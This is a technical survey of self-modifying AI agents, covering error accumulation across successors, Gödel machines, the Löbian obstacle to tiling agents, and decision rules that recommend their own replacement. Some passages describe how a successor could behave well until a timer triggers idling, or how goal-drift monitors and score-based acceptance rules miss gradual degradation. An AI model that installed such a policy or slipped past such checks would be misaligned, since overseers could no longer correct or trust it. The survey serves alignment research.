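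Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, also uses one belief for actions and percepts, with a reflective oracle to make the predictions consistent. Its main advantage is that the agent can learn that it doesn't fully control itself. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, whereas self-reflective AIXI can learn to predict that it will misbehave there and stay away. The agent also avoids dividing by zero when it considers actions it is very unlikely to take, because its belief gives every finite history a nonzero probability.

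Of all these proposals, self-reflective AIXI comes closest to a guarantee about an agent's later behaviour. Wyeth stated a theorem that an agent will act almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will go on choosing actions by the same rule in the true environment. He has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated, because the agent may undervalue actions that it never takes. In the island example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own rule, under which it stays on the island. To estimate the value of jumping, it must suppose that it jumps, which would refute the hypothesis that it follows the rule. Its estimate therefore depends only on the remaining 1% of its belief. If that 1% consists of policies that jump and sink, the agent expects that jumping would drown it, so it stays on the island.

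## How do small errors add up over repeated self-modification?

Theorem 16 covers only agents that never choose an action worth even slightly less than the best one. Tětek and colleagues show that when an agent does make small errors, the harm from self-modification depends on the kind of error. If its knowledge is slightly wrong, it can lose only a limited amount, and the limit stays the same however often it rewrites itself. But if it makes slightly inferior choices, it may end up behaving as badly as possible.

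The analysis uses the model of Everitt and colleagues, with agents that foresee their successors' choices. It measures the loss from a given step onward as the gap between the best value the agent could still achieve and the value it will get. It doesn't discount this gap back to the first step, because the aim is to measure how the agent will perform for people who depend on it later.

### Four kinds of imperfection

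The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for the size of an error.

- An ε-optimiser takes actions whose value is at most ε below the best available.
- An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by at most ε on every history.
- An ε-ignorant agent has a slightly wrong belief. After any history and action, the probability it gives to any set of percepts is off by at most ε. (The ignorant agents of the earlier sections had a different fault, which was to plan as if their present policy would make all later choices.)
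- An impatient agent has a discount factor γ below the correct one, γ*.

The last three agents optimise perfectly, but with slightly wrong knowledge. The table gives the limit that Tětek and colleagues prove for each kind of loss, and its value when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss from step t onward | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior choices | the smaller of ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 at step 67 |
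| Wrong utility function | 2ε / (1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong belief | 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step |
| Wrong discount factor | formula below | 87.2 at every step, if γ* = 0.99 |

The most an agent could lose is 10 in the first three rows and 100 in the last, where the correct discount factor gives the future more weight. The limit for impatient agents is

(γ*^k + γ*^(k−1) − 1) / (1 − γ*) − γ*^(k−1) × (γ^k + γ^(k−1) − 1) / (γ^(k−1) × (1 − γ)),

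where k is the number of steps it takes the agent's own discounting to reduce a reward to half or less. For γ = 0.9, k is 7.

### Why errors of knowledge don't grow

Suppose an agent's estimate of every policy's value is off by at most 0.1. It may overrate a poor policy by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so choosing the poor one loses at most 0.2. Since the agent optimises perfectly by its own estimates, Theorem 16 applies. Its successors' choices are as good by those estimates as its own would have been, so they also lose at most 0.2.

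If the correct utility function gives 1 for working and 0.98 for idling, but the agent's gives 0.99 for both, the agent may idle forever. It would then lose 0.02 utility per step, or 0.2 in total, which is exactly the limit.

A wrong belief can reduce value more because its effects compound. Suppose a machine scores 1 at every step until it first breaks down, and 0 afterwards. It never breaks down at low speed, but at high speed it has a 0.02 probability of breaking down at each step. If it assigns a probability of 0.01 at both speeds, it may always run fast. Its value is then 8.3 instead of 10. This loss of 1.7 slightly exceeds the limit of 1.65 in the table because the published formula treats the first step's score as settled. If that score is still uncertain, the limit is 1.83.

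The impatient agent can lose the most. Suppose it must choose between full utility for seven steps with nothing afterwards, and nothing for seven steps with full utility afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, the options are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

So an error that doesn't grow can still cause a large loss. The guarantee also requires the error to be small after every history, including unusual ones that no designer has tested. An agent with accurate beliefs about its workshop but absurd beliefs about what would happen outside it is not ε-ignorant for any small ε.

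### Why errors of choice can grow

Theorem 7 of Tětek and colleagues bounds the expected loss of an agent that is an ε-optimiser at the first step and whose belief and utility function are modification-independent. The loss from step t onward is at most ε / γ^(t−1), and never more than 1 / (1 − γ). The proof is the same as the earlier one for perfect optimisers, except that the first agent may lose up to ε. If δ is the loss from step t onward, γ^(t−1) × δ can therefore be at most ε.

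To show that an agent can come close to this limit, they construct a chain of policies, each of which installs the next. In workshop terms, a machine scores 1 for each step of work and 0 for each step of idling, so the most it can lose is 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 that begins 66 steps ahead counts as

0.9^66 × 10 = 0.0096.

A machine that tolerates a loss of 0.01 can adopt a chain of successors that works for the first 66 steps and then idles forever.

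| From step | Loss in the example | Limit in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0096 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| 40 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

The machine's plan never changes, but its loss grows as the idling gets nearer, because each step that passes removes one factor of 0.9 from the discounting.

Reducing the tolerance delays the damage only slightly. For each tenfold cut, the machine must work about 22 steps longer before it idles. With a tolerance of one in a million, it could start idling at step 154. The discount factor has more effect. With a tolerance of 0.01, the machine must work for 917 steps before it idles if the discount factor is 0.99, but only 8 if it is 0.5.

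The damage may also come early if it is unlikely enough, because the theorem limits only the expected loss, averaged over the percepts the agent might receive. The successor described earlier idles for ever if a warning lamp lights during the step in which the machine installs it. If the chance of that is 0.001, the expected loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which the machine tolerates. But if the lamp does light, the successor idles from step 2. Tětek and colleagues give a similar example, though they attach the bad behaviour to the common percept instead of the rare one, which must be a slip.

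The deterioration matters little by the first machine's discounted calculation, in which the total loss is less than 0.01. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that it is harmless if the designers care only about discounted utility. It becomes serious if the designers introduced the discount factor for convenience, for example because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. In slides for a 2021 workshop, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask for alternatives.

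### When the successors are tolerant too

The theorem requires only the first agent to be within ε of the best. It doesn't depend on each successor accepting another small loss until the losses become large. In the example, the second policy in the chain already misses a tolerance of 0.01, because its loss from step 2 onward is 0.0106.

The effect of repeated tolerance depends on what each successor compares its plan with. If every successor must stay within 0.01 of the best value still achievable, the machine can never idle, because a single idle step loses 1 in value, measured at the time of that step. The chain above would break this rule at step 2.

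If each successor instead compares a new plan with the plan it inherited, the losses accumulate. At step 1 the machine plans to work until it idles from step 67. At step 2 this plan has a loss of 0.0106, and the successor accepts any plan that is at most 0.01 worse. It can therefore bring the idling forward to step 61, for a loss of 0.0200. The next successors can bring it forward to steps 58, 56, 55, 54, 53 and 52. The process stops there, 15 steps earlier than first planned, because idling one step sooner would now add more than 0.01 to the loss.

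Measured from step 1, idling from step 52 onward is a loss of 0.046, over four times what the first machine would tolerate. The first machine accepts the first change only because it fails to predict what its successors will accept. The forum post *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* calls this kind of mistake a "Schelling shift", in which an agent changes a parameter without anticipating that its next version will be more willing to change it further. In the post's example, the parameter is the agent's adherence to a constraint, and the first version is confident that keeping at least 95% of it is safe. If every later version also kept 95% of what it inherited, less than half would remain after 14 rounds.

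### Would an agent that cannot modify itself do better?

Tětek and colleagues also prove a limit for agents with all four imperfections at once, which is the sum of the four separate limits. If the agent cannot modify itself, the first term stays at ε instead of growing.

For this to hold, an agent without self-modification must remain within ε of optimal at every step. Their formal statement requires this only at the first step, which isn't enough. For example, a fixed policy could work for 66 steps and then idle forever. Its loss is 0.0096 measured from the start and 10 measured from step 67, the same as for the chain of successors. Such a policy must exist, because in Everitt and colleagues' model every self-modifying policy has an ordinary counterpart with the same value.

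Game theorists had already drawn this distinction. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) compares two definitions of nearly optimal play. One discounts every possible improvement back to the start of the game, and the other measures it when the player could make it. In one example, which doesn't involve self-modification, a single player chooses at each step whether to continue or to end the game with a penalty of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, a plan to end the game after 44 steps is nearly optimal by the first definition, but the second requires the player to always continue.

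An agent that can't modify itself is safer only if it keeps enforcing the error tolerance. If it runs the same search at every step and always finds an action whose value is within 0.01 of the best available from that point, it can't carry out a plan to idle. Self-modification is dangerous because it lets the agent replace this search with a policy that doesn't enforce the tolerance.

### Worst-case and typical losses

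The theorem describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly, and that deterioration might be much slower than this. They analysed the worst case because designers of powerful systems need guarantees.

Tětek and colleagues also consider utility functions and beliefs whose errors are random at each history. With the same numbers as before, random errors in the utility function cause an expected loss of 0.05 in one simple environment, compared with a worst case of 0.2. For random errors in belief, the expected loss is about 0.11, compared with a worst case of 1.65. These averages are taken only over the errors, in environments they designed to make the errors matter.

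They give no such average for inferior choices, the one kind of error that can grow. A simple case suggests how far the average might fall below the worst case. Suppose the workshop machine never plans to idle, but at each step has about a one in 9,000 chance of accidentally installing a successor that idles for ever. Its expected loss is 0.01 at the start, the same tolerance as before, and only about 0.08 from step 67 onward, compared with 10 in the worst case. The chance that it has become an idler reaches one half after about 6,200 steps. The typical decline is therefore far slower than in the worst case, but it still ends in complete failure because nothing repairs the machine.

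Experiments with language models provide little evidence about which pattern is more realistic. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports that models kept their core value keywords through repeated self-modification, but cautions that this doesn't guarantee aligned behaviour. The models also differed greatly in when they stopped, from immediately to after 101 rounds.

Tětek and colleagues suggest a fully probabilistic model as future work. They also ask whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their present model this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be prone to the same errors.

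### Possible remedies

The worst case assumes that the agent can install any policy that has a name. The limit in Theorem 7 still applies to an agent with fewer options, but that agent may be unable to come near it. If the only policies available to the workshop machine are "always work" and "always idle", a tolerance of 0.01 rules out idling, because idling would lose 10 straight away. The danger returns once the machine can install a policy with a timer. Designers would therefore have to exclude policies that behave well now and badly later, which is difficult if the policies are arbitrary programs.

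*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues for a different restriction, on how complex the agent's models can become. Drawing on work by Wang and colleagues, it says that general guarantees about learning survive self-modification only if every model the agent can reach stays below a fixed limit on capacity. Otherwise, a finite amount of correction may no longer carry over to new situations. Such a limit would help people correct an agent, but it wouldn't exclude the timer, which is a very simple program.

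Another option is to stop discounting and plan for a fixed number of steps. Tětek and colleagues leave this case for future work, but their proof extends to it easily. Without discounting, a later loss counts in full at the start, so an agent that tolerates a total loss of 0.01 can never have an expected loss above 0.01 from any later step. Mailath and colleagues likewise note that their two definitions coincide without discounting. However, the guarantee ends with the last planned step.

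Designers could also monitor the successors. For systems that repeatedly improve themselves, *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" that combines semantic, lexical, structural and distributional signals. Such a monitor might catch a gradual shift, especially if it compares each version with the first one and not just with its predecessor. It would be less likely to catch the machine that idles from step 67, because that machine behaves perfectly until then.

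Monitoring can also fail because the test is too limited. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that face 2k tasks under a time limit. With k = 10, the first program solves all 20 tasks, but too slowly to score on any of them. Each update makes the program fast enough at one more task but unable to do another. After ten updates the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 20 to 10. An acceptance rule based on the measured score approves every update, even if the score is measured without error.

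This is consistent with the result that errors of knowledge stay limited. Each change is small, but the measurement is badly wrong from the start because it gives the best program a score of 0. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. It is still unknown how fast the true score could fall if the source of the updates adapted to the schedule of these checks.

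## Can an agent prove that its successor will serve the same goal?

An acceptance rule that relies on measurement can approve one harmful change after another. An agent could avoid this by changing itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. If the axioms behind the proof are true, small errors don't accumulate.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) works out such a design in detail. The machine's first program has two parts, which share the computer's time. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs about the machine itself.

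The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the possible environments, the rewards and costs, the rules of probability, the utility function and the machine's own initial program. The program can contain its own description by quining. Only three instructions add a line to a proof. They copy in an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or record what the machine has just read from its own memory, so a proof cannot contain an invalid step.

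The search produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, and it stops when a proof ends in a "target theorem":

expected utility of switching to the rewrite at time t > expected utility of leaving the program as it is.

The theorem specifies a time t because checking and switching take time. If t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and its axioms.

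Schmidhuber's initial search method gives every possible proof-writing program a weight and a matching share of the time. If a program with a weight of one in a million would find a certain proof in n steps, the whole search finds it within several million times n steps. Such constant factors, which theorists of algorithms usually ignore, matter for a machine with a limited life. Schmidhuber's remedy is to let the machine rewrite its search method as well.

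### What the optimality theorem promises

Leaving the program as it is means continuing the search, so the target theorem compares a rewrite with everything the machine might find later. Suppose the workshop machine now earns 0.5 per step, which is worth 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. A candidate rewrite would earn 0.6 per step, for a value of 6, but it would delete the proof searcher. If the search is five steps away from a rewrite that earns 0.8 per step, continuing is worth

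5 × (1 − 0.9^5) + 8 × 0.9^5 = 6.8,

and the machine cannot validly prove that the candidate is better. If the other rewrite is 20 steps away, continuing is worth only 5.4, so the target theorem is true and the machine may find a proof of it.

Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 is the general result that whenever the machine carries out a rewrite, doing so has a higher expected utility than waiting for the search to produce an alternative. He calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but it is only the machine's best option given the proof searcher it has. A different searcher might have found a much better program.

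The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite any of its code. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove a target theorem, and that it must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but the theorem also needs them to be true. Suppose one axiom falsely states that idling brings more parts than working. If the machine's other axioms contain no information about parts, this one doesn't contradict them, yet the machine could use it to prove that it should idle. The axioms don't have to describe the environment exactly, because Schmidhuber lets them specify a set of possible environments.

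Readers asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could install a bogus utility function with huge rewards, and whether a useful first rewrite could lead to destructive later ones. He replied that the target theorem uses the present utility function and covers all consequences of a rewrite, including further rewrites. One proof is therefore enough for all later generations, and he writes that all "meta-levels" collapse into one. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, the Gödel machine is a realistic agent.

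This account correctly describes what a proof would establish, but it doesn't settle whether the machine can find one when its successor will also act on proofs.

### From "proved safe" to "safe"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents take an action, such as building a successor, only after proving that it is safe. An action is safe if it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters.

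The parent should be able to approve a successor that uses the same proof system, without first working out everything the successor will do. An agent that could work out all of its successor's actions in advance would gain little by building it. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, describe the wider aim as reasoning reliably about future versions of an agent that may be far more intelligent than the agent is now.

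Let T be the proof system that the agent and its successor both use, and suppose it includes ordinary arithmetic. The agent tries to approve the successor as follows.

1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves in T: "If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe."
2. Before it may build the successor, the parent must prove in T: "If the successor takes an action, then the action is safe."
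3. To get from one statement to the other, the parent needs T to prove, for every action open to the successor: "If T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe."
4. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe.
5. The successor could also take actions that T does not prove safe, such as flooding the workshop. For these the parent cannot complete the argument, so it cannot approve the successor.
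6. The argument does work if the successor uses a weaker system whose proofs T can show to be true. But that successor will need a still weaker system for its own successor.

If T is consistent, the parent cannot prove that the successor will never flood the workshop. The successor's rule permits flooding if T proves that flooding is safe, so the parent would have to prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so T would then be proving its own consistency. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent system of this kind.

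The obstacle disappears if the successor may use only proofs up to a fixed length, because the parent can check all of them. But this requires the parent to do much of the successor's thinking in advance.

### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". The logician Martin Löb showed that

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

His proof uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability: L is equivalent to "□L → φ". Standard methods in logic guarantee that such a sentence exists. The rest of the proof takes four steps in T.

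1. If L is provable, then so is "□L → φ", because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable. Combined with step 1, this gives □L → □φ.
3. By assumption □φ → φ, so □L → φ.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to L. T has therefore proved L, which gives □L, and so φ.

If T could prove "if flooding is provably safe, then it is safe", it could also prove that flooding is safe. A system that could prove the same kind of conditional for every statement could prove every statement, including false ones.

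### The descending chain

Let T0 be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let T1 be T0 plus axioms that guarantee that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same guarantee for T1, and T3 adds it for T2. An agent that starts with T3 can begin the following line of successors.

| Generation | Proof system | Why the parent can approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T3 | Chosen by the designers |
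| 2 | T2 | T3 guarantees T2's proofs |
| 3 | T1 | T2 guarantees T1's proofs |
| 4 | T0 | T1 guarantees T0's proofs |
| 5 | Only part of T0 | T0 cannot guarantee all its own proofs |

Starting with a stronger system delays the end of the sequence but doesn't prevent it. The designers could choose a system that guarantees the proofs of T0, T1, T2 and so on. Its first successor must still use one particular system from that list, such as the millionth, which leaves only finitely many weaker systems for later successors. Logicians can extend the list with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. Yudkowsky compared the agent's proof strength to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens as cells divide.

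The agents also lose mathematical ability over the generations. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, and new ones grow after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. T0 can prove this for any particular height of tree, but not for all heights. T1 can prove it for all heights, because T1 implies that all of T0's separate proofs are correct. The fourth generation in the table therefore cannot prove a general theorem that the third could.

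### Too much trust

Designers could try to reverse the chain, so that T0 guarantees the proofs of T1, T1 guarantees those of T2, and so on forever. In the simplest version, this leads to contradiction, because raising every index by one turns a T0 proof into a T1 proof, so T0 ends up guaranteeing its own proofs.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a repair in which each guarantee applies only if the system's number, n, does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, every n meets this condition, and T0 can check any particular n. But T0 cannot prove that all of them meet it, which blocks the translation from one level to the next. All the systems then keep at least the strength of ordinary arithmetic. However, T0 can prove that the tower would be contradictory if every n met the condition, so an agent that used T0 would wrongly conclude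 that ZF, the foundation of most mathematics, is inconsistent.

A second danger is that the agent puts off its task forever. Fallenstein and Soares show, in a model based on formal logic, that naive designs run into either the Löbian obstacle or this failure, which is called the "procrastination paradox". Suppose the workshop machine must press a button at some point, but may leave it alone today if it can prove that a successor will press it. If the machine could rely on its successor's proofs, it would reason that the successor will either press the button or prove that a later one will. It would conclude that the button gets pressed either way, and leave it alone. Every successor would reason the same way, so no machine would ever press the button.

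This agent considers the whole future, but it waits forever because it relies on an endless chain of proofs, each depending on the next. Lattimore and Hutter's agent also waited forever, in that case because it looked only two steps ahead.

### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also presents "parametric polymorphism", which forum writers credit to Benja Fallenstein. It adds to the proof system a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number. The axioms do not determine which number, and they include this limited form of trust:

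if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Here φ(κ) is any statement that may mention κ. The agent now acts only after proving that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. Its successor starts one step later and follows the same rule in the same system. The parent can infer from the successor's proofs that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after the handover. If the parent has also checked the present step, that covers the κ steps its own rule requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to check. The parent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same system.

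Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the system never proves the full statement "if φ is provable, then φ is true". It gets a weaker conclusion, about κ − 1, and only if κ is positive. The system cannot prove that κ is positive.

The system is consistent if ordinary arithmetic is sound. With κ = 0 the new axiom has no effect, so the axioms are true. If they are true for κ = n, then anything the system proves is also true for κ = n, which is what the new axiom requires for κ = n + 1. So the axioms are true for every whole number κ, and people who reason outside the system can conclude that the agents stay safe for any number of steps.

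The agent itself cannot draw that conclusion. It is also unclear what κ would mean to the agent, or what believing such axioms would involve. The method suits goals like "never flood the workshop", because any failure happens after a finite number of steps. It is less suited to "press the button eventually", because however many steps pass without a press, the agent could still press the button later. The designers would therefore have to set a deadline.

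The mathematician Nik Weaver responded to the 2013 paper with a different kind of logic, in which agents reason about what they may assert instead of what they can prove. According to Weaver, if such a system's arithmetic is sound, the system in effect verifies its own soundness. To do so, it gives up the standard assumption that a statement must be either assertible or not assertible.

### Comparing the successor with the parent

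The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* presents a toy version of the problem. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X is a "winner" if it answers yes to chocolate and every later program in every chain of accepted successors does too. X may consult an oracle that reports whether Peano arithmetic can prove a given statement.

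A program that refuses all successors is a winner, and so is one that accepts only exact copies of itself, but neither can improve. A program that accepts a successor Y when arithmetic proves that Y is a winner is more flexible, but the Löbian obstacle prevents it from accepting itself.

Designers might therefore ask for less, and let X accept Y when arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", but X would then accept every program, including those that refuse chocolate. Call the quoted sentence S. By definition, a winner accepts only winners, so if X accepts Y, S is true. X accepts Y exactly when S is provable, so arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, it then proves S. This argument works for any Y.

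The post's solution is to count steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X always takes chocolate, and accepts Y if arithmetic proves:

for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then Y cannot lose within n steps.

When Y = X, this is a tautology, so X accepts itself. It also accepts every program that arithmetic proves to be a winner. The earlier collapse does not recur, because if X accepts Y and cannot lose within n steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n − 1 steps.

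The proof that X wins goes one step at a time. X takes chocolate, so it cannot lose within one step. If arithmetic proves only truths, no program that X accepts can lose within one step either, so X cannot lose within two, and so on. This argument assumes that arithmetic is sound, so it convinces people who accept that, but X could not use it to prove itself a winner. X only needs to show that its successor is no worse than itself. This seems enough to preserve the goal if the designers have good reason to think the first program is safe.

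The rule probably excludes successors with stronger proof systems. If Y follows the same rule but uses axioms beyond Peano arithmetic, it may accept more programs than X would, and Peano arithmetic usually couldn't prove those extra programs safe. A reply to the post suggests an even stricter rule, under which X accepts Y only if arithmetic proves that Y always takes chocolate and accepts nothing that X would reject. Under that rule, no later generation can accept a program that the first would reject.

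*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) keeps the chocolate example but changes what the parent must prove. A program counts as "good" if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good. The program in the post takes the chocolate and accepts Y when it can prove that Y is good. To accept itself, it must prove that every successor it accepts is provably good, which follows trivially from its acceptance rule.

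The word "and" in the definition matters. If "good" meant "safe, or provably good", then any provably good program would be good by definition. By Löb's theorem, every program would then count as good, including unsafe ones.

The parent program accepts the simpler, self-rejecting program and everything that program accepts. But it rejects a program that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, although anyone who believes the proof system is sound can see that this program is safe. To accept it, the parent would have to infer "Y is provably good" from "it is provable that Y is provably good", which Löb's theorem blocks. According to the post, the method is brittle, and somebody proposed the same idea 13 years earlier.

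### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might require only a high probability, rather than certainty, that its successor will keep the goal. Stuart Armstrong examined whether Löb's theorem would still apply if "T proves φ" were replaced with "the agent assigns φ a probability of at least 0.99".

Step 2 of Löb's proof then requires the agent to know its own probabilities exactly, which it cannot do. The sentence "the agent assigns this sentence a probability below 0.5" shows why. If the agent knew that it assigned 0.5 or more, it would be certain that the sentence was false and should assign 0. If it knew that it assigned less, it should assign 1. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that an agent can still know its own probabilities to within any margin above zero. If it assigns L exactly 0.99, it can be certain that it assigns L more than 0.9899, but not that it assigns L at least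 0.99. The proof fails because step 2 needs the agent to be certain that it assigns L at least 0.99.

This removes one barrier, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noted in 2013 that nobody had yet designed an agent that acts on this limited self-knowledge.

Small doubts can also add up over generations, as the workshop machine's small risk of accidentally installing an idler did. A reader of *Working through a small tiling result* suggested shrinking the allowed doubt fast enough to keep the total small. If the first handover may fail with probability 0.01, the next with 0.005, and so on, halving each time, the goal survives forever with probability at least 0.98. But each generation must then hold its successor's risk of failure to half of what the previous generation was allowed. The post's author replied that one also needs a reason to trust the probabilities on questions of safety.

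Logical inductors offer a partial reason for an agent to trust its later self. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements long before it could prove or refute them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. In the long run, if it learns that its later self will assign a statement probability p, it assigns the statement roughly p now. An agent based on an inductor can therefore defer to its later self without proving that its later self is right.

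Researchers have used this to prove a restricted tiling theorem. At each step, an agent based on a logical inductor takes whichever of two actions has the higher expected utility. It also considers letting some other algorithm make its next few choices. Over time, the expected gain from handing over those choices shrinks to zero or becomes negative, even after the proof scales utility up to offset the shrinking effect of later actions. The agent eventually has no reason to replace its own way of choosing, at least by this comparison.

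The conditions are severe:

- The number of choices handed over must stay fixed as time goes on. Trust over a longer stretch depends on trust at each step within it, and there may never be a time when the agent has learned all of these at once.
- The alternative algorithm must be simple enough for the agent to compute its actions in advance. This excludes any successor as powerful as the agent itself, the case that motivated the 2013 paper.
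- The utility must be a known function of the actions alone. An environment that predicts the agent and penalises whatever it is about to do would give it a reason to change.
- The agent must already judge correctly how well it would choose after actions that it never took. Wyeth's swimmer, who stays on the island because it wrongly expects to sink, breaks this condition.
- The agent must remember its past actions. If its later self will have forgotten some of them, the present agent has less reason to defer to that self's judgement.

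So the theorem avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem mostly when the parent could have predicted the successor anyway. It also holds only in the limit, so it allows any finite number of mistakes.

### Does the obstacle limit the Gödel machine?

Theorem 4.1 is unaffected, because it covers only the rewrites that the machine carries out. The obstacle limits which rewrites those can be.

The machine can accept some candidates without trusting a successor's proofs. One example is the candidate that earns 0.6 per step and deletes the proof searcher. Its successor proves nothing, so the machine can calculate the candidate's value directly. The machine must also show that continuing is worth less, which is possible if it can prove that its search will find nothing better for the next 20 steps. Schmidhuber gives a similar case, in which the best plan is to press a lever forever and the machine saves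 time by deleting most of its software.

The difficulty arises when the successor will keep searching for proofs. Suppose the machine considers switching to a slightly modified proof searcher. It must show that the new version will earn more than the old one, and the natural argument is that the new searcher will also make only changes that it has proved useful. This argument requires the machine to infer that what its successor proves is true, which is step 3 of the tiling argument. MIRI, the research institute where Fallenstein and Soares worked, says in its summary of their paper that such an agent cannot justify "even obviously safe rewrites".

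Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worthwhile, but this seems doubtful in general. A faster search produces the same rewrites sooner, which helps only if the rewrites are good. The machine cannot assume the rewrites are good merely because its searcher will have proved that they are.

The target theorem helps in one way, because it compares the new program with the old one, much as the step-counting rule compares Y with X. The machine could give the time it saves to the part that deals with the environment and let the search continue at its old pace. If the extra time doesn't affect what the search finds, both versions make the same rewrites at the same moments. The machine then only has to prove that the extra time is useful, not judge the rewrites. Löb's theorem blocks the general argument for trusting a successor's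 proofs, but special arguments like this one may still succeed.

The machine may also change its axioms. In Schmidhuber's example, it replaces or supplements them with theorems it has derived from them, which shortens proofs but doesn't make the system stronger. A machine that starts with T3 could also install a searcher based on T2, which would put it on the descending chain.

Schmidhuber argues that these limits shouldn't worry anyone, because if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". That is true of many unprovable improvements, but designers who believe that T is sound can see that a successor using T is as trustworthy as its parent. They cannot permanently give the machine this belief, because adding it as an axiom turns T into a stronger system, whose soundness the machine again cannot prove.

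The restriction affects the Gödel machine's ability to rewrite its own proof searcher, which Schmidhuber considers its main advance. He criticises Marcus Hutter's earlier designs because their proof searcher is fixed, so they can never remove slowdowns that can exceed a factor of 10^1000. The Gödel machine is supposed to escape such slowdowns by rewriting its searcher, but the obstacle makes those rewrites the hardest to prove useful.

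## Can an agent trust future choices that it cannot predict?

The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, and Löb's theorem prevents it from finding many useful proofs. An agent that compares expected utilities doesn't need a proof. It can leave a choice to its later self because it expects that choice to be good, just as we can trust a strong chess player without knowing the next move. But some agents have reason to expect bad choices from their later selves, even if their goal will never change.

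### Decision rules that recommend their own replacement

A utility function ranks outcomes. To act on it, an agent also needs a decision rule, which determines how it uses its beliefs to compare actions. Causal decision theory is a standard decision rule that scores each action by what the action would cause.

In Newcomb's problem, an almost perfect predictor puts $1,000 in one box. It puts $1 million in a second box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent then takes either both boxes or only the second. Its choice can't affect what is in them, so taking both yields $1,000 more whether or not the second box is empty. A causal agent therefore takes both, and almost always finds the second box empty.

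Suppose this agent can rewrite itself the day before the prediction. Installing a rule to take only the second box would cause the predictor to put $1 million there, so by its current rule, the agent should make the change. Its utility function, which counts money, stays the same. Theorem 16 does not exclude this, because it assumes modification independence, which rules out a predictor that responds to the agent's installed policy.

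*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats a decision theory that recommends its own replacement as in some sense inconsistent. Defenders of causal decision theory can reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational choices, and that a rational agent might turn itself into almost anything if someone powerful enough rewarded it for doing so. Others say that which action is right and what kind of agent to be are separate questions, a view that the forum essay *Coherent care* links to the philosopher William MacAskill. The essay rejects this separation, arguing that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose and that good advice should not put those decisions in conflict.

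A causal agent that can rewrite itself and expects to meet such predictors will not keep its decision rule, whichever side is right about rationality, so designers don't need to settle that dispute.

### Updateless decision theory

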